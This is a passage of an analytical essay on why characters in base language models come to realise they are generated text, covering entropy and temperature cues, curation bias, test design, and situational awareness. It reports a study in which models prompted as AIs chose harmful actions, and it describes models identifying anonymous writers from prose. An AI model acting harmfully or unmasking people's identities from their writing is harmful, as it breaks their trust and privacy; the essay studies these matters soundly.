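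The entropy test compared a model's own answers with other models' answers. Because machines wrote all the answers, even a base model that could perfectly separate machine text from human text would have shown no gap. The answers were also competent replies to ordinary questions, which would have given a character little to notice.

G. and Lindsey's own work gives another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the missing gap. They told the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B that there was an even chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to judge whether they had. For example, they asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". On the five topics where this worked best, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the correct answer, that the opening had been planted. They then replaced the model's stored record of the question with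 the record of a question that asked for the planted word, such as haggis, and left the answer unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 on four of the five topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

So the model's verdict depended on how the words on the page compared with the question and the answer the model was set to give. G. and Lindsey looked for the signal that changed the verdict and found none of it in the part of the activations that tracks entropy and surprise. If measured certainty and the stated verdict have separate causes even in one post-trained model, a flat entropy result in a base model is a poor guide to what its characters will say.

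A character in a base model probably has no plan to compare a sentence with, so she has to rely on the text to notice that the sentence isn't hers. G. and Lindsey gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as to think of a sport or a philosopher, and sampled 50 continuations of each. The post-trained version returned to the same favourite topic far more often, as if it had settled on one before its first word, while the base version chose many different topics. When they planted an opening such as "Haggis is" after the open request, the post-trained version became less certain about what followed than when the same opening came after a request for haggis. The base version became more certain, presumably because it hadn't yet settled on a topic and the opening supplied one.

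The tests count against some enthusiasts' stronger claim that lucid characters in base models report on the model's internal workings. Evidence from Gemma and OLMo suggests that base models' statements about their internal states are unrelated to those states, so a character's correct account of next-token prediction probably comes from general knowledge.

### Temperature as a cue

One of G. and Lindsey's results does concern base models, and it may bear on what a character can notice. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continue passages of web text at different temperatures and tracked the entropy of its next-word predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, as the text grew. At a temperature of 1, entropy stayed about the same throughout. At lower temperatures it fell steadily, and at high temperatures it rose.

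The explanation involves surprise, which is the same −log p that training tries to keep low. If a program draws tokens exactly according to the model's probabilities, the average surprise S equals the entropy H. G. and Lindsey found that the change in entropy from one token to the next follows a rough rule:

(change in H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here a is a positive constant and β is the drift that remains when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. For the base model, β was close to zero, so entropy moved only when tokens were more or less surprising than they should have been. (For the post-trained model in chat format β was strongly negative, and its entropy fell even without unusually predictable tokens.)

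Temperature creates this kind of mismatch. Suppose a model gives three possible words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, for an entropy of 0.80 nats. At a temperature of 1.5, the program picks the unlikely words more often and the average surprise rises to 0.99 nats. At 0.7, it picks them less often and the average falls to 0.63. The program applies the temperature to the model's output, so the model doesn't receive the setting as input, but the text contains evidence of it.

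An ideal reader could detect this trace quite quickly. If every choice in a text were like the one in this example, 100 tokens sampled at a temperature of 0.7 would typically favour "sampled at 0.7" over "sampled at 1" by about 34 to 1, and 100 tokens sampled at 1.5 would favour the higher setting by about 24 to 1. At 1.1, which is closer to what many fiction writers use, the same confidence would take about 1,500 tokens. Because human prose has no temperature setting, a page where almost every word is a little too predictable or a little too odd is evidence that a machine wrote it, even if it has no blunder that a person would notice.

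There is some reason to think a base model has access to this evidence. G. and Lindsey found patterns in the base model's activations that track how surprising the latest token was, and when they pushed activations towards the high-surprise end, entropy went up. But they didn't look for characters who put the evidence into words, and the rise in entropy doesn't require any recognition. Text sampled at a high temperature gets worse as it goes on, which makes the next word harder for any reader to guess. The same cue can also lead a model to treat its own text as somebody else's. In G.'s authorship test, the post-trained Llama stopped claiming its own summaries once their temperature reached 2.5.

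Temperature probably affects lucidity mainly through anomalies, which become more common as it rises, and loops, which become more common as it falls. If one user reports that a model's characters often suspect they are dreaming, and another reports that the same model keeps breaking off to discuss text generators, they may simply have used different temperatures.

If a model predicted perfectly, text sampled at a temperature of exactly 1 would contain dream stories as often as human text does after the same opening. In the earlier example of the Victorian novel, the phone would appear at that point in about 1 run in 4,800, raising the chance that the text is a dream story from 2% to 95%. In every other run, that chance would fall very slightly, and the average over all runs would stay at 2%. At a temperature of 1.2, the phone would become more than three times as likely relative to a word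 that the model had given an even chance, and more stories would turn into dreams than the model's 2% estimate implies.

A perfect base model at a temperature of 1 would therefore produce lucid characters no more often than one would expect from its training text. Any excess would have to come from the temperature, a person choosing among branches, or the model's imperfections, including its lack of practice with its own output. One LessWrong commenter wrote that larger models often become aware that they are generating text because generated text drifts away from the training data, and another asked whether this happens in base models at a temperature of 1. The flat entropy of Llama 3.1 70B suggests that any drift at that setting is small, but G. and Lindsey used only 20 continuations per temperature, all of web text, and errors have more room to build up in a long story.

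A tester with 405B base could find out whether the trace that a higher temperature leaves in the text is enough to make characters lucid. One group of stories would begin with a page the model wrote at a temperature of 1.2, and another with a page it wrote at 1. The tester would discard any page with an obvious mistake, and the model would then continue every story at 1. If more characters became lucid in the first group, the cause would have to be the wording of the opening page, because the model would have written the rest under the same conditions.

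## How far the informal comparisons can be trusted

One genuine transcript is enough to show that a base model can produce a lucid character. To show that one model produces them more readily than another, an observer has to test both models the same way and record the sessions in which no lucid character appeared. Users have rarely done either, and most of the resulting errors favor the newer model, so it may look more lucid than it is.

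### One main observer

Janus seems to be the only person who has published a comparison of base models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 based on personal use. Alexander's account of GPT-3 retells janus's. Gaspode's remarks on code-davinci-002 and GPT-4 base became public because janus quoted them, and Chakrabarti knew janus's idea about inconsistencies when he wrote up his own sessions. This doesn't in itself favour either model, but janus's habits of prompting, reading and choosing can affect every comparison, with nobody else's to average them out.

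Janus also had much more experience with GPT-3 than with GPT-4 base. *Janus*, a half-joking wiki profile, credits janus with hundreds of hours on GPT-3 as well as studies of code-davinci-002. The two deep sessions with GPT-4 base are too few to establish a rate. If exactly one of them had contained a lucid character, the true share of sessions with one could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

The comparison also favours the newer model because janus was a beginner in the early GPT-3 sessions but had spent about three years learning to write prompts and spot promising branches before trying GPT-4 base. If lucid text came sooner with GPT-4 base, that practice may be part of the reason.

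The models also had different users. Davinci had many casual users, while GPT-4 base went to selected researchers, many of whom were already interested in whether models know what they are. Even if both models were equally likely to produce lucid characters, a larger share of GPT-4 base's users would have been watching for them.

Most of janus's reply came from Discord messages, and janus planned to write something more suitable for outsiders later. People tend to message their friends about sessions that astonished them and seldom mention ordinary ones.

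### Expectation and the reader

All these users knew which model they were using and that the later one was supposed to be better. Their expectations matter because the texts are often ambiguous. Chakrabarti thinks code-davinci-002 may have applied the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument (that we could be living in a simulation) to an abstract legal case in one of the lawsuit branches, but he calls this reading "charitable/generous". A reader who expects more of GPT-4 base will probably be more charitable to it.

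Alexander's readers showed how unreliable such judgments can be. One opened the Harry Potter chapter and thought no AI could have written it, then realised that a human had written that part. Another quoted the sentence about Harry's mind looking up at the stars, called the prose awful, and couldn't tell whether GPT-3 or the human novelist had written it. If readers can confuse the two, knowing the source of a passage probably influences how much awareness they find in it.

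### Prompts written by an expert

The best-known sessions used very different prompts. GPT-3 continued a fan novel, code-davinci-002 was given a prompt about robots who had just learned that they were simulated, and GPT-4 base was given a description of GPT models. The robot prompt hinted most strongly at the model's own situation, so the comparison overstates code-davinci-002's lucidity.

Giving every model the same prompt wouldn't fully solve the problem if janus had written it. Janus found that GPT-4 base could infer a good deal about its user from a few paragraphs of careful writing. It tended to treat anything janus had helped to write, even a chat log, as a LessWrong post, usually from 2020 or 2021. Text by janus on LessWrong is very likely to be about language models, and a weaker model that couldn't identify the author would give that subject a lower probability. GPT-4 base might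 therefore turn to self-description sooner partly because it could identify the author, and a similar prompt written by a stranger might not have the same effect.

A rough prompt has the opposite effect. GPT-4 base reacted badly to flaws in a prompt, and janus found it hard to improve a poor one by choosing good branches. Someone who reused a sloppy opening that had worked well with code-davinci-002 might get dull or broken text and conclude that GPT-4 base produced fewer lucid characters. Janus doubted having seen the best the model could do.

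### Missing failures and missing text

Users tend to publish the sessions that worked. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions with davinci, of which 1% produced a lucid character, and 200 with GPT-4 base, of which 10% did. They would have 100 stories from davinci and only 20 from GPT-4 base, so anyone who counted stories would rank the models in the wrong order. Counting stories favours whichever model was used in more sessions. This bias has less effect on one person's impression that something happens "even faster", but that person is still likely to remember the eventful sessions best.

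The comparison favours GPT-4 base because few people could read its output. Anyone could read davinci-era stories such as the Harry Potter chapter, and Alexander's readers soon found faults in that chapter. Janus couldn't yet publish GPT-4 base's output, so the reply has only the word "redacted" in place of one especially good passage. GPT-4 base's passages might have survived the same scrutiny, but only a small group could check. Janus could have published a count of lucid branches without quoting the output.

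The reply includes disappointments, such as the lack of overt self-awareness in the first session. Someone who only wanted to impress readers would probably have left that out, so there is little reason to doubt janus's honesty, but janus could still be wrong about how often lucid characters appear.

### How choosing favours the stronger model

Curation can make a stronger model look more lucid than a weaker one even when each of its usable branches is no more likely to be lucid. Suppose that 5% of usable branches from either model turn to self-reference, that the user always picks such a branch when there is one, and that a ten-step text counts as lucid if it turns to self-reference at any step. If the weaker model produces one usable branch per step, the share of lucid texts is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If the stronger model produces four, the user sees 40 usable branches in ten steps, and the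 share is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%.

| Usable branches per step | Lucid within ten steps | Step by which half the texts are lucid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 14th |
| 2 | 64% | 7th |
| 3 | 79% | 5th |
| 4 | 87% | 4th |

This resembles what janus described with GPT-4 base, where four continuations were almost always enough to find one worth continuing, and more than half of the unused branches and cut-off ends were good enough to bookmark. At janus's 100 tokens per step, going from one usable branch to four in the table moves the halfway point from about 1,400 tokens to about 400. A user would naturally call the model with four usable branches faster, although the rate per usable branch is the same.

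The stronger model could even have a lower rate. With four usable branches per step, a 1.3% rate per branch would make 40% of its texts lucid, the same share as for the weaker model at 5%.

The example exaggerates in some respects. Janus chose branches for interesting and consistent text, which often led to self-reference but not always. If a self-referential branch is only twice as likely to be picked as any other, the figure for four usable branches is 56%, compared with 40% for one. The calculation also assumes that the branches are independent. Janus found GPT-4 base harder to steer, which suggests that its four branches may have resembled one another. If they always turned to self-reference together, choosing among them would make no difference and the figure would drop back to 40%. A patient user of the weaker model could also keep generating until there were four usable branches, which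 would take longer but remove the advantage.

Curation can also hide lucidity. A user who avoids self-reference and has four usable branches must accept it only when all four contain it, which happens about once in 160,000 steps. With one usable branch and no patience, the same user would end up with lucid texts 40% of the time. In janus's first session with GPT-4 base, the wish to follow a planned outline may have hidden lucidity in this way. The user's taste has more influence with a stronger model, in either direction, and people who write about lucid characters usually like them.

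### The argument over bits of selection

Some of Alexander's readers wanted curated stories to come with a measure of how much selection was involved. One wished that janus had reported the number of branches considered for the Harry Potter chapter, just as scientists should correct their results for the number of comparisons they make. Without that number, this reader couldn't tell how impressed to be.

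Another reader replied that janus usually does give a measure, in bits. Choosing one of n options counts as log₂ n bits, so picking one paragraph out of four is 2 bits, and doing this for ten paragraphs in a row is 20. The essay *good ai samples* similarly treats choosing among generated pictures as a question of how much information the person choosing has added.

A third reader objected that this counts only the choices that led to the published text. Suppose a user gets a decent story after 4 bits of choosing, spends hours searching hundreds of other sentences without finding anything better, and publishes the first story. Its label would read 4 bits, although the user had picked it from hundreds of candidates. The objector compared this with a well-known comic in which scientists test jelly beans of twenty colours for a link with acne and announce the one colour that seems to have it.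 Ignoring the other nineteen would be dishonest even if the scientists had tested that colour first. The reply was that janus does measure the process, with 2 bits for the first paragraph, 2 for the next, and so on.

The reply doesn't answer the objection, because adding up the choices along one path still leaves out the abandoned paths. But the objector conceded that the smaller number is informative, since it shows how little choosing the model needed to produce that story.

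Both positions are consistent with reading the number as an upper limit on how much the user's choices could have helped, provided that the user counts abandoned work. Picking one of four samples can make any particular outcome at most four times as likely as in a single sample, so ten such choices can raise its probability by a factor of at most 4^10, or about a million, which is 20 bits. If the user writes eight stories this way and publishes the best, the limit rises eightfold, which adds 3 bits.

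A ceiling on the effect of curation isn't much use for comparing models. In the example with four usable branches, the user makes 20 bits of selections, but the chance of lucidity only rises from 40% to 87%, a gain of about 1.1 bits. The other choices affect tone, plot and anything else the user cares about. A user who gets only one usable branch out of four also makes 20 bits of selections, but all of them go to rejecting nonsense, and the chance of lucidity stays at 40%. Both texts would carry the same label, although curation made only the first much more likely to be lucid.

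### What exploration finds

The best argument for expert exploration is that a fixed test can only reveal what its designer thought to look for. Defenders of open-ended use of base models often cite two incidents. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used GPT-4 base as a writing assistant, and the character he was talking to kept insisting that Drexler had written the text. A Haskell programmer gave the model two paragraphs of a draft blog post and, after about two rounds, got back a link to the place where she kept her drafts, and the link contained her name. Most tests at the time gave tuned chat models a list of set tasks, which was unlikely to include guessing who the user was.

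Janus then quantified that discovery using comments by Gwern and Beth Barnes. Because janus had described the prompt, another user could run it ten times on each of two tuned OpenAI models. GPT-4's chat version named Gwern every time and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so nine times, although the base model davinci-002 had given his name only a tiny probability. Within one discussion thread, the claim held up but became more complicated. Nobody tested the claims about lucid characters this way, because nobody else had a prompt and a count to work with. Still, janus's record on authorship is a reason to take the impression about lucidity seriously as a hypothesis.

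Researchers who study animals have had the same argument. In Carrigan's *Naturalism in the study of LLMs*, Larissa Schiavo defends what she calls naturalism, in which an observer watches a subject in its usual environment and takes notes, as Jane Goodall did with chimpanzees. Schiavo considers it one tool among others. An example from the primatologist Frans de Waal supports her. Scientists had long believed that humans were uniquely good at recognising faces, but they had mostly tested other primates on human faces. Other primates do very well with faces of their own kind. Asking a base model directly whether it is simulated may be a similar mistake, since it normally continues documents.

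Controlled tests may still be useful. In *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the speaker suggested that AI researchers had neglected good experimental methods developed for babies and animals. Researchers needed those methods because babies and animals can't answer a questionnaire.

One advantage of studying language models over chimpanzees is that an explorer can save the exact text that led to a strange remark and continue it a thousand times. The explorer can also change one sentence at a time to see which one mattered. A Loom tree keeps the branches the user rejected. The four branches at the first fork are short uncurated runs, because the user has not yet chosen anything. Anyone with a collection of old trees could count how many of these first branches contain lucid characters, although few characters would become suspicious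 within 100 tokens.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would use ordinary story openings as prompts, with no mention of dreams, machines or writing. People who have never written about AI should write them, so that the style gives no useful clues to a model good at recognising authors. The openings should be new, because a model may have memorised a published novel, and free of mistakes, because GPT-4 base reacted so strongly to flaws. Every model would get the same openings, temperature and maximum length, and nobody would choose among the results.

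To tell a 5% rate of lucidity from a 10% rate, the number of runs needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the models are really the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, n comes to about 430. A difference as large as 5% against 20% would take only about 75 runs of each model, so a small pilot could test the more dramatic impressions. Telling 1% from 2% would take about 2,300.

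These figures assume that the runs are independent, and that assumption is safest if each run starts from a different opening. Ten runs from each of 43 openings would take less work to prepare, but some openings will lead to lucid characters more often than others. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between runs from the same opening, the tester could need about 620 runs per model instead of 430.

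At 2,000 tokens each, 430 runs come to about 640,000 words per model, longer than *War and Peace*. A tuned chat model could mark the passages that might be lucid, and people could then score those passages and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the chat model missed. It would probably miss vague suspicions at degree 1 more often than open statements about language models.

The judges should score the passages in random order without knowing which model wrote them, with human-written continuations mixed in. Even so, they will often recognize davinci by its prose. It would help if they answered narrow questions, such as whether the character says her world is text and in which words, instead of giving an overall impression of awareness.

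Two judges should score each passage, and the tester should report their agreement as Cohen's kappa rather than as a raw percentage. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of passages on which the judges agree and c is the share expected by chance. If each judge marked 5% of the passages as lucid at random, they would still agree on about 90% of them, because both would call nearly everything not lucid, but their kappa would be about zero.

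The tester should also decide beforehand which degree of lucidity is the main result. With four degrees and several models, at least one comparison is likely to look significant by chance.

A second group of runs could test the effect of curation. A program would generate four branches at each step, discard the incoherent ones and choose among the rest by a fixed rule, such as picking the strangest. If two models had equal rates without the program but the newer one had a higher rate with it, curation would explain what users had noticed. A gap without the program would support janus's impression.

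### The models that are left

Nobody can now run this test on all four models, because OpenAI has retired davinci and code-davinci-002. OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, but there is no sign that it offers this for models this old.

GPT-4 base isn't on OpenAI's retirement lists, and there seems to be no public information on whether researchers can still use it. OpenAI scheduled the last version of the original GPT-4 chat model for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so the base model's future is doubtful. If any researcher still has access, 430 uncurated runs would be more useful than another year of impressions.

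Llama 3.1 405B base is the only one of the four that outsiders can certainly still test, because its weights are public. They could compare it with other open base models, such as BLOOM and GPT-J, which Chakrabarti expected people to keep using for this sort of work. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as davinci, but it is a poor substitute because its training text was different and much of it was not in English.

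The only evidence left to analyse for davinci and code-davinci-002 is whatever their users saved. Janus and the members of the AI Safety Camp team may still have trees with thousands of rejected branches. Counting the lucid ones by model would give the first figures for either model.

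## Capability, training data or the user: what could explain a trend

Suppose a fair test had shown that lucid characters became more common from davinci to GPT-4 base. The cause might be that GPT-4 base is better at inferring from a page that a machine wrote it. Or it might have seen more writing about language models in training and be imitating it. Or it might recognise the kind of person who wrote the prompt and continue with the subject that person usually writes about. All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about models that outsiders can still test.

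### Capability: inferring more from the page

The capability explanation assumes that text from a language model differs from human text in ways a reader can detect, that a better predictor detects more of these differences, and that a model that treats a page as machine-written is more likely to have a character say that it is.

If all three hold, lucidity should also come sooner in a better model. Suppose 1 in 10,000 texts like the one on the page is machine-written, and a model gets 0.01 nats of evidence per token from the wording that this text is one of them. (One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) The model needs 9.2 nats to reach even odds, which takes about 920 tokens. A better model that gets 0.03 nats per token from the same wording needs only about 310 tokens.

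The premise about detectable differences becomes less plausible as models improve, because a better model leaves fewer traces in its text that it could detect. Tests of authorship give some support to the premise about better detection, since GPT-4 base inferred far more from a page than a weaker model did. The entropy of base Llama and OLMo models was flat on machine-written answers, which doesn't support that premise, but the test was too weak to rule it out.

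The most doubtful step in the capability explanation is the one from inferring that a page is machine-written to remarking on it. Most machine-written text, such as spam, automatic translations and product descriptions, never mentions its origin, so a model that recognizes a page as this kind of text should continue it in the same manner, without a lucid character. A remark about the machine becomes likely only if the page resembles documents in which somebody discusses generated text, such as a blog post with samples from GPT-2. The explanation therefore also depends on how many such documents were in the model's training data.

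### Training data: imitating newer text

The data explanation attributes the trend to changes in the training text and does not require characters to work anything out. Training data with a later cut-off contains more writing about language models and, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a great deal of text written by chatbots. A base model reproduces different kinds of text in roughly the proportions found in its training data, so a newer one will write more speakers who say they are AIs.

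In the example above, newer training data would raise the starting odds that a text is machine-written. If 1 text in 100 is machine-written instead of 1 in 10,000, the weaker predictor needs 4.6 nats of evidence and reaches even odds after about 460 tokens instead of 920. A user would notice the same speedup whether the model had become a better predictor or the web contained more chatbot text.

The best evidence that text about AI changes a base model comes from an experiment that held model size fixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what their training data contained about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI and text about villainous machines such as HAL 9000, in total 9.30% of the pretraining data. The other two got ordinary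 web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a well-behaved and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios.

| Training data | Harmful choice, scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Harmful choice, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
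| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues compared base models of identical size, so the differences come from the training text. But the prompt told each model to speak as an AI, so the results show how a base model plays an AI, not how often it does so without being told to. The study also didn't vary the amount of chatbot output in the training text. Quantity alone doesn't explain the effect, because the extra documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference outside the scenarios they covered.

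The dates seriously weaken the training data explanation. GPT-4's training data largely ends before ChatGPT existed, so chatbot output can't account for a rise in lucid characters between davinci and GPT-4 base. If new data caused the rise, it could only be the two more years of writing about GPT-2 and GPT-3, including samples that enthusiasts published. Even that can't explain why, to janus, GPT-4 base seemed to produce lucid characters faster than code-davinci-002, whose training data ends just three months earlier. Three more months of web text is a poor explanation. OpenAI may have changed its mix of sources between the two models, but it hasn't published the mix.

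Another objection is that imitation would show up mainly in certain kinds of text. The phrase "As an AI language model" comes from chat transcripts, and from essays and reviews that people pasted from a chatbot without reading. A model that imitates those documents will produce authors and chat partners who call themselves AIs, but it is unlikely to give the phrase to a fictional lighthouse keeper. A tester who counts every mention of a language model could therefore find a steep rise where one who counts only characters in stories finds none.

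However, stories about text that knows it is text have also entered the training data. A LessWrong commenter calls such ideas tropes, says GPT invented at least half of them, and says models now use them as stock phrases. When asked to add an entry to janus's page of "prophecies", Claude Opus 4, a chat model from Anthropic, wrote a warning not to open the file because its words knew they were being read. The request made the theme inevitable, but the imitation was polished enough to suggest that lucid text now has conventions a model can copy even when no anomaly in the text prompts it.

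### The user: recognising who is writing

The user explanation relies on what Janus and others call truesight, a good base model's ability to infer a good deal about an author from prose. People who look for lucid characters often write about language models elsewhere, so text by them is likely to be about language models. A model that recognises such a writer will continue accordingly, and the user will see a story turn towards the model generating it with no apparent cause.

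When GPT-4 base had little of janus's writing, it made mistakes that janus compares to those of people who have read only scraps of that writing. The model placed janus too close to the middle of a familiar social group and inferred a more typical background, a more conventional education and more ordinary reasons for being interested in GPT than janus has. It also inferred that janus was more fanatical and more naive about existential risk than janus is. Most of these errors went away once the model had enough good text to rule out a stereotype.

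The mistakes matter because a wrong identification could push a story in the same direction as a correct one. A stereotypical AI fanatic is at least as likely as janus to write about machines waking up, and the ominous warnings that GPT-4 base produced would also fit such an author.

The clearest measurement is janus's test with LessWrong comments. Compared with davinci-002, GPT-4 base gave the correct author about 66 times the probability for Gwern's comment and about 576 times for Beth Barnes's. Only LessWrong commenters received substantial probabilities, though the prompt never mentioned the site. Janus argues that few people have published detailed, shrewd remarks about language models, and fewer still lack the mannerisms of academics or alignment researchers, so a short comment can narrow the author to a handful of candidates. GPT-4 base gave Barnes only 6%, but janus expected someone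 that identifiable to be named within a dozen or so attempts. This is roughly consistent with the 52% chance of at least one correct name in twelve independent draws at 6%.

GPT-3 had a weaker form of the same ability. Another LessWrong user tested it on new tweets from accounts with more than 10,000 followers and estimated that its top three guesses included the right author about 10% of the time, after a rough correction for tweets that gave the author away.

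By 2026, chat models could identify a writer from private text. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished writing, including high school work and genres she had never published in. Earlier models had usually given flattering wrong names. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), she got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, so the model was probably not reading her account details. The texts included a student progress report and a film review.

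The ability isn't confined to well-known writers like Piper. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet and found that Claude reliably named him from his prose, although it said it didn't know who he was when he asked directly. The *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle tested Claude with a chapter of an unpublished science fiction novel, and FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes her as saying that it needed 1,132 words to identify her. It needed fewer for the eulogy she gave for her mother.

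These lengths give a rough idea of how much evidence prose contains. If Piper was one of a million plausible authors, raising her to even odds takes 13.8 nats of evidence, or about 0.08 nats per token over 125 words. On the same assumption, McArdle's chapter supplied about 0.009 nats per token. The invented figures in the capability example, 0.01 and 0.03, lie within that range. Evidence about which human wrote a page differs from evidence that a machine wrote it, but a model that can extract the first kind may well be able to extract the second.

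All these 2026 results come from post-trained models, so they are better evidence of what the prose contains than of what base models do with it. Post-training can also hide a model's ability to identify an author. One commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* found that results on a small set of samples had got worse since Opus 4.7. Another thought the results depended almost entirely on the unpredictable effects of post-training. The second commenter wanted to see the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro tested with a blog post followed by "Posted by". The user who got a blogger's pseudonym out of Llama 3.1 405B base thought base models were much better at identifying authors than chat models.

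Recognition of the writer could produce a large trend by itself. Suppose a model's text turns to the subject of language models 40% of the time when the model recognises the writer as someone who writes about AI, and 1% of the time otherwise. A model that recognises the writer in 1% of sessions will turn to the subject in about 1.4% of them, and a model that recognises the writer in 60% will do so in about 24%. The rate rises about seventeenfold even though the characters are no better at noticing anything.

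Some reports don't fit the explanation that the model recognizes the user. Janus's first long session with GPT-4 base should have been ideal for recognition, yet it produced only indirect allusions. Chakrabarti got lucid characters from code-davinci-002 with prompts in the manner of Lem and Vinge. Nothing suggests that the model knew who he was, and his subject matter is enough to explain the result. The model also has less evidence of who the user is in a long Loom session, because it writes most of the text itself. The user's choices still provide some evidence, but less than the user's own sentences do.

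### What each explanation predicts

Comparing Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4 base helps separate the effect of training data from that of compute, because the two models probably used similar compute but their data cut-offs are more than two years apart. Comparing the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 helps isolate the effect of size, because Meta trained them on the same data. The predictions below are for uncurated runs at a temperature of 1.

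| Explanation | 405B base compared with GPT-4 base | Llama 3.1 405B base compared with 70B base |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | About the same, or slightly more lucid characters | More, mainly on pages with subtle clues |
| Training data | Clearly more, many of them naming ChatGPT | About the same |
| User | The same for unknown writers; probably more for people who write about AI | The same for unknown writers; more for people who write about AI |

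If the data explanation is right, the two Llama sizes should produce lucid characters equally often, because each would reproduce them about as often as they appear in the training text. This holds only if imitating such characters takes no skill. In the experiments with invented chatbots, larger models were better at using facts that appeared only in their training data, so a larger Llama might also make more use of the same text about language models when writing a story. A rise with size would then be evidence that capability and data work together, and only a flat result would be easy to interpret.

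The comparison between 405B and GPT-4 base has a similar weakness, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training sources. If 405B base produced far more lucid characters, training data would be the natural explanation, and a test of the characters' wording could strengthen it. If the characters are imitating text about chatbots, they should use chatbots' stock phrases and name ChatGPT regardless of the surrounding text. If they are inferring that they are generated, they should respond to particular oddities in the text and become less common when a tester removes them.

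Janus's impression that GPT-4 base was faster than code-davinci-002 fits the capability or user explanation better than the training data one, because the two models' training cut-offs are so close. The authorship test against davinci-002 supports a premise that the capability and user explanations share, that a stronger model infers more from the same page, so it doesn't favour either one. The experiment on AI discourse supports the main premise of the training data explanation but concerns a different behaviour. Nobody has published the counts for Llama that would test the predictions in the table.

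An easier first step would be to have two models released by Tice and colleagues continue the same few hundred stories. One was trained on ordinary web text and the other without most discussion of AI, so any difference in the number of lucid characters would have to come from the training text. At 6.9 billion parameters, though, both might produce almost none, and the comparison would then be uninformative.

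### Whether base models have situational awareness at all

Many researchers would deny that a base model can know it is a language model, and if they are right, the capability explanation needs careful wording. Under Berglund and colleagues' strict definition, a situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and has self-locating knowledge, meaning that it applies what it knows to itself. They illustrate the last condition with a Brad Pitt who has amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He knows the fact but won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. They judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness and met neither of the last two conditions, though they expected this to change.

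One reason for the denial is the training objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that situational awareness is "only minimally relevant" to predicting the next token, and G. and Lindsey add that a model in pretraining never encounters the consequences of its own output. Another reason is that base models haven't been told their names. In the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, a 2026 post about training on documents that describe a model's intended behaviour, one of Li, Wichers and colleagues assumes that a base Llama "doesn't know it is llama", because they teach it that later. Tests of introspection also support the denial. Base models did no better than chance, and *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect even in the post-trained 405B.

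The reply to the argument from training is that pretraining still gives a model a small incentive to develop situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues give the example of deduplication, in which developers remove documents that repeat earlier ones. If the rule is to drop any document that shares 2,000 tokens with another, then a document that has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens must differ at the next. A model could predict this if it had read how its own dataset was made and knew that the description applied to it. It could also use the list of people who had opted out, or the dates between which each source was collected. A LessWrong commenter argued that such knowledge becomes more useful as developers clean their data more strictly. The response to this was that situational awareness matters in pretraining, but less than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts on the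 world. Berglund and colleagues concede that a model might learn these regularities from examples without needing the description.

Berglund and colleagues also suggest that self-knowledge could arise without improving prediction. Most of a model's training text comes from American websites of the 2020s, a very odd sample of everything people have written, and a model could explain the oddity by inferring that the reader is a language model. Self-knowledge might also improve prediction, because the data include text by other language models, which a model might predict more easily by drawing on its own workings than by imagining a human author. On this argument, chatbot text makes self-knowledge useful to newer base models as well as giving them phrases to copy. Berglund and colleagues call the whole discussion speculative, and the base models tested since then have not shown the entropy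 gap, which is mild evidence against the part about chatbot text.

Another reply is that the question is badly posed. A base model can portray many speakers, and a LessWrong post on situational awareness in language models argues that it makes more sense to ask about a particular character than about the model. *Self-awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal* separates self-knowledge, self-location and introspection, and treats each as a matter of degree. A character at degree 4 can rely on general knowledge instead of introspection.

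*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a user who asked GPT-3.5 to print the source code at its own web address. The model invented code that called a large language model much like itself. The paper attributes this to training data that contained enough about OpenAI to make such code plausible. The model was nearly right about itself without access to the facts. A lucid character can also be right from general knowledge alone, so an accurate statement from one doesn't refute the view that base models don't know what they are.

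They deny that there is a stable ability to apply self-knowledge wherever it is relevant. Evidence for that ability would have to be information that is neither on the page nor part of general knowledge. For example, a character could correctly say which of two unfamiliar passages the model writing her would predict more easily.

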